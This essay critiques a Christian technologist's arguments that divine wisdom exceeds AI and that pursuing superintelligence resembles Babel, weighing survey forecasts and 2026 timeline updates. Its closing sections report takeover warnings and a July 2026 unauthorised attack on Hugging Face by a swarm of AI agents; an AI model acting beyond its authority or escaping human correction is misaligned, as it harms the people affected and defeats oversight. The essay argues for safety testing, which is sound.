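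Ng accepts that people can assess systems for some moral qualities. In the abstract for her 2023 talk, printed that year in the American Scientific Affiliation's *Moving Forward Together*, she asks about truth and fairness, and whether digital infrastructure benefits people or makes them afraid of it. Her essay lists harmony, peace and a sense of justice among the effects of wisdom, and one could look for these among people who follow a machine's advice.

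But Ng also calls wisdom "uniquely human". If that is part of her definition, no machine can be wise, however good its advice. If it is a claim about what machines can do, a machine that consistently gave better advice than wise people would refute it. She writes that a superintelligence would have to surpass human wisdom as well as human intelligence. This challenge is meaningful only if a machine could conceivably be wise.

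### Receiving wisdom from God

Ng defines divine wisdom as the human spirit receiving God's revelations, which God grants to those who ask in humility. She cites the "secret and hidden wisdom" of 1 Corinthians 2:7 and the promise in Jeremiah 33:3 to reveal "great and unsearchable things". In the first passage Paul is writing about salvation through the crucified Christ, and in the second God is speaking to Jeremiah about the destruction and restoration of Jerusalem, so neither is about technical ideas. Exodus 31 would suit Ng's argument better, since God there fills the craftsman Bezalel with the Spirit so that he can make designs in gold, silver and bronze.

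Ng believes she has received this kind of help. In the AI and Faith interview, she describes combining work with prayer, waiting on God, and receiving images and ideas from outside her normal way of thinking. She says this contributed greatly to her patents, and in her Christianity Today profile she calls them a testimony of "co-creating with God through the Spirit". She told Salt&Light that when an idea is foreign to her thinking, she knows it is from God.

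That is a weak test of where an idea came from. People who don't pray also have ideas that seem to come from nowhere, and Alpöge's surprising suggestion came from Claude. Ng also gave a more ordinary explanation when she told AI and Faith that she is frustrated with the status quo, looks at a technology from many perspectives, and treats empathy as a starting point for innovation. A believer can accept both explanations, since God could work through her habits. But the patents can't show which is right, because examiners can check whether an invention is new but not whether God revealed it.

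Her slogan, "DW > AI", means that divine is greater than artificial and wisdom is greater than intelligence, according to *Bio Brief*. A 2025 report from AI and Faith gives "Divine Will" instead of "Divine Wisdom", which turns the slogan into a claim about whose purposes should guide AI. Christians will readily agree that God is wiser than any machine, but God is also wiser than any human, so the slogan alone does not rank people above machines. For that, Ng needs the further claim, reported by Church for Vancouver, that being made in God's image gives humans access to divine wisdom and that AI will never have it.

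If divine wisdom consists of truths, people can write them down and a machine can process them. Many Christians believe the Bible is written revelation, and its text is in the training data of language models. Ng would presumably say that having the words is different from receiving wisdom from God, and a person can know the Bible by heart and still be a fool. But then the difference between people and machines lies in the spirit's connection with God, which nobody can observe.

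In 1 Kings 3, two women claim the same baby, and Solomon orders a soldier to cut it in half. One woman gives up her claim to save the child, and Solomon recognizes her as the mother. The people infer from the verdict that God's wisdom is in him. If a machine produced an equally good way to identify the mother, she would still get her baby back, but Ng would still say that the machine had no access to divine wisdom.

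## Superintelligence as a Tower of Babel

Ng compares the pursuit of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human cognition in every domain, to the building of the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11:1–9, people who share one language settle in Shinar and start to build a city with a tower meant to reach the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and stay together. God confuses their language and scatters them over the earth, and they stop building.

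Ng's Christianity Today essay opens with a supercomputer that Microsoft built with OpenAI and unveiled in May 2020. Ng took artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be OpenAI's goal, and she saw three similarities between pursuing it and building the Tower of Babel. Both groups of builders sought supremacy, one through a tower and the other through a singleton able to dominate people. Both wanted glory for themselves instead of for God, and both trusted what they had made more than their Creator. She told Salt&Light that the ASI agenda insults God by underrating how intricately he made people, and insults people by devaluing what they can do.

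Ng claims that pursuing ASI is prideful, that achieving it is impossible, and that the attempt wastes resources. Each claim needs its own evidence. Pride, for example, does not make a project impossible, since the pharaohs were proud and still finished their pyramids.

### What was wrong at Babel

The story is poor support for the claim that ASI is impossible. In Genesis 11:6, God says of the builders, "Nothing that they propose will now be impossible for them." Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, quotes the verse in the Catholic magazine America and comments that the danger is that the builders really are powerful, not that they mistakenly think so. They fail because God stops them, and nothing in the passage suggests that they lacked the materials or skill to finish. A believer might expect God to stop ASI too, but that would not make it "unattainable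 by nature", as Ng suggests it may be.

The charge of pride fits the story better and has a long tradition, though scholars disagree about it. An article on Oxford University Press's OUPblog finds at most a hint of pride in the text, which does not clearly say what was wrong with the tower or that the builders meant to storm heaven. In Christianity Today, the magazine that published Ng's essay, the Old Testament scholar John Walton calls the wish for a name and a community normal and unobjectionable. According to The Christian Century, Theodore Hiebert, then at McCormick Theological Seminary, argued in 2007 that the story presents the world's many cultures as God's design rather than a punishment.

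Chopra-McGowan was responding to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, which also uses Babel to warn against technological arrogance. She thinks God scattered the builders partly to keep them from consolidating too much power, since people who all depend on one system are easier to monitor and control. This reading suits Ng's singleton. Ng already objects to concentrated power on the internet, and she told the Beatrice Institute that nobody wants the big platforms to be its "war lords". The reading also avoids an oddity in her essay, which describes the singleton as a bid for the supremacy of mankind even though it could dominate mankind and would at most make its owners supreme for as long as it obeyed them.

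Pride also depends on motive, and people work on AI for different reasons. Church for Vancouver mentions technologists who have spoken of "making god", which is the attitude Ng condemns. But a researcher who hopes the same system will cure her father's cancer is not seeking glory. Trusting in what humans make can't be the fault by itself either, because Ng holds up electricity as a model of what technology can do for people. She says that ASI defies the order of Creator and creature, but a machine that outperformed humans would not outrank God. It would threaten humans' rule over what they make, which is a reason to keep control of it.

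### A function of time or of nature

In the essay, Ng asks whether ASI is "a function of time", meaning that enough years of research will produce it, or "a function of nature", meaning that something about humans or machines rules it out. She left the question open in 2020, but in the Beatrice Institute interview she answered that it is a function of nature, because nobody can replicate the human spirit.

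If Ng is right about the spirit, a machine will always lack something that people have. But her definition of ASI requires only that the machine exceed human cognition, and in her version of Turing's test it only has to outperform the person every time. Judges can score that test without knowing what either is made of, so lacking a spirit would not by itself disqualify a machine.

Ng accepts that machines can do some kinds of mental work better than people. She told Salt&Light that there are "a lot of things where machine is more capable than man", such as processing large volumes of data accurately. To show that ASI is impossible, she therefore needs to identify mental work that can't be done well without a spirit. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that creative insight isn't an example.

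Ng's best reply is her demand that ASI surpass human wisdom too. This is fair, because Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the idea of superintelligence, has included "general wisdom" among the areas where it would surpass the best human brains, so a system that proved theorems brilliantly but gave terrible advice would not qualify.

If wisdom can be recognized by good advice and decisions, ASI could still be developed given enough time. If wisdom instead requires a spirit, ASI in Ng's full sense is impossible. Even then, a machine that outperformed every scientist, general and lobbyist would change the world just as much, whether or not theologians called it superintelligent.

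### The survey behind her dates

Ng writes that experts saw a 90% chance of AGI by 2075 and a 75% chance of ASI by 2105, which is 155 years after Turing's paper. She doubts that 155 years is long enough for humans to create an intelligence superior to the one God created.

The dates come from a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Ng's definition of AGI is stricter because it also requires machines to match people in self-understanding.

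The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Ng quotes only the later date, which makes the machines seem further off than the respondents thought. But 28 respondents said they would never be 90% confident, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians.

The 2105 date appears to come from adding 30 years to 2075. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely it was that, once human-level machines existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years. The median answer was 75%. For someone who held both median views, the chance of superintelligence by 2105 would be at least 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. It would be higher if human-level machines arrived early, so Ng's 75% is a reasonable approximation.

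That 75% depends heavily on who replied. The largest group was 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that they were the most enthusiastic about completing the survey. Their median was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

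### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al.) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Judged by performance, such an AI would be close to Ng's ASI, and it would arrive more than 75 years before her date.

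The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a small group that has changed its dates repeatedly. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November change was mainly due to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

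METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to the many sceptics. The exact year could easily be wrong, but it is no longer safe to assume, as Ng's essay did, that ASI is "yet far off".

A forecast can't show whether a machine has a spirit. But if some part of thinking requires one, progress should stall when machines reach that part, and in 2026 it sped up. Ng said in the Beatrice Institute interview that she hoped to be "absolutely long gone" by 2105, but she may live to see her prediction tested if the new forecasts are even roughly right.

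### Augmented cognition and opportunity cost

Ng would rather see the money and talent go into augmented cognition and other uses that help people directly. In her essay, she judges a better direction for AI by how many people benefit and how much, and mentions healing the sick, managing resources better and relieving stressed workers. She told AI and Faith that AI could transform factories, government and healthcare as electricity did in the second industrial revolution.

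Her own project, "AI for Me", is an example. Most apps are what she calls "AI for everyone". They use general algorithms and public data, and everybody gets the same app. She calls the improvement that AI for Me brings to its user the "augmentation factor". If a nurse could review twelve patients' readings an hour with an assistant and eight without, the factor would be 1.5, provided she made no more mistakes. Ng also believes that people should own and control their personal data, which she regards as an extension of the person.

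Resources used to pursue ASI can't be used elsewhere at the same time. For example, a chip that is training a larger model can't also analyze hospital scans. If ASI is impossible, as Ng believes, then any effort to build it that serves no other purpose is wasted.

Most of the effort does serve other purposes, though. Less than three years after her essay criticized OpenAI's ambition, Ng recommended the company's ChatGPT as a companion for creative work. Research on general-purpose language models also helps more specialized products. A voice assistant for health workers, like the one in her start-up's plans, is more useful if it understands whatever a nurse says.

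General research and useful applications compete more directly when companies design products. A company can build a system that helps a nurse decide which patient to see first, or one that decides for her. It can choose to replace her without any interest in superintelligence, so abandoning ASI would not by itself produce the kind of AI Ng wants.

By her own measure, ASI might be a better investment than a personal assistant. If it is possible, and people could direct it towards curing diseases, it could help far more people. Her argument about waste therefore holds only if ASI is impossible or too dangerous to build. She argues that it is impossible, but says much less about the danger.

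### Governing AI without fear

Most of the risks Ng does discuss come from people misusing AI or trusting it too much. She told AI and Faith that she worries about hidden bias, the Chinese government's use of face recognition to control people, and misinformation that influences elections. She also worries that people will hand over decisions to AI, which she considers far inferior to human wisdom. According to Church for Vancouver, she warned in her 2025 talk that AI can distract young people from their calling in life and that "the evil one" will exploit the increase in knowledge.

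She nevertheless told Christian leaders to choose faith over fear and to accept a priestly role in governing technology. "If the church is afraid of AI, who will guard the truth?" she asked. She includes lay Christians in this role as well as clergy. She told the Beatrice Institute that God calls the 99% of Christians outside full-time ministry to serve him where they work, and she founded the ministry Kingdom on Earth to prepare them. On this view, Christian engineers, lawyers and officials would do much of the work of governing AI.

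According to the abstract of her 2025 talk, Ng also thinks professionals must speak up about what AI can and cannot do. By late 2026, that duty includes telling churches that AI can do more than she has said it can.

It also includes telling them about the danger of losing control, where AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can't stop them. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Christiano called for a pause. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to make sure a superhuman AI researcher does what people intend. Ng does not mention that respondents to the survey she cites gave, on average, a 31% chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

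To be dangerous in this way, a machine needs to be good at things like planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, but it doesn't need a spirit. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents made an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*. If Ng is right, those agents carried out the attack without having a spirit.

Ng's belief that machines can have intelligence without compassion or a moral compass should make her more worried about this, because a very capable system of that kind is close to what safety researchers fear. She does not say that no machine could ever outwit people, though those who hear only that divine wisdom is greater than AI may conclude this. Her belief that God told humans to subdue the earth, including AI, counts against that conclusion. People can't govern a system they can't correct or switch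 off, so anyone who accepts that mandate has a reason to support safety testing, and a pause if the tests go badly.
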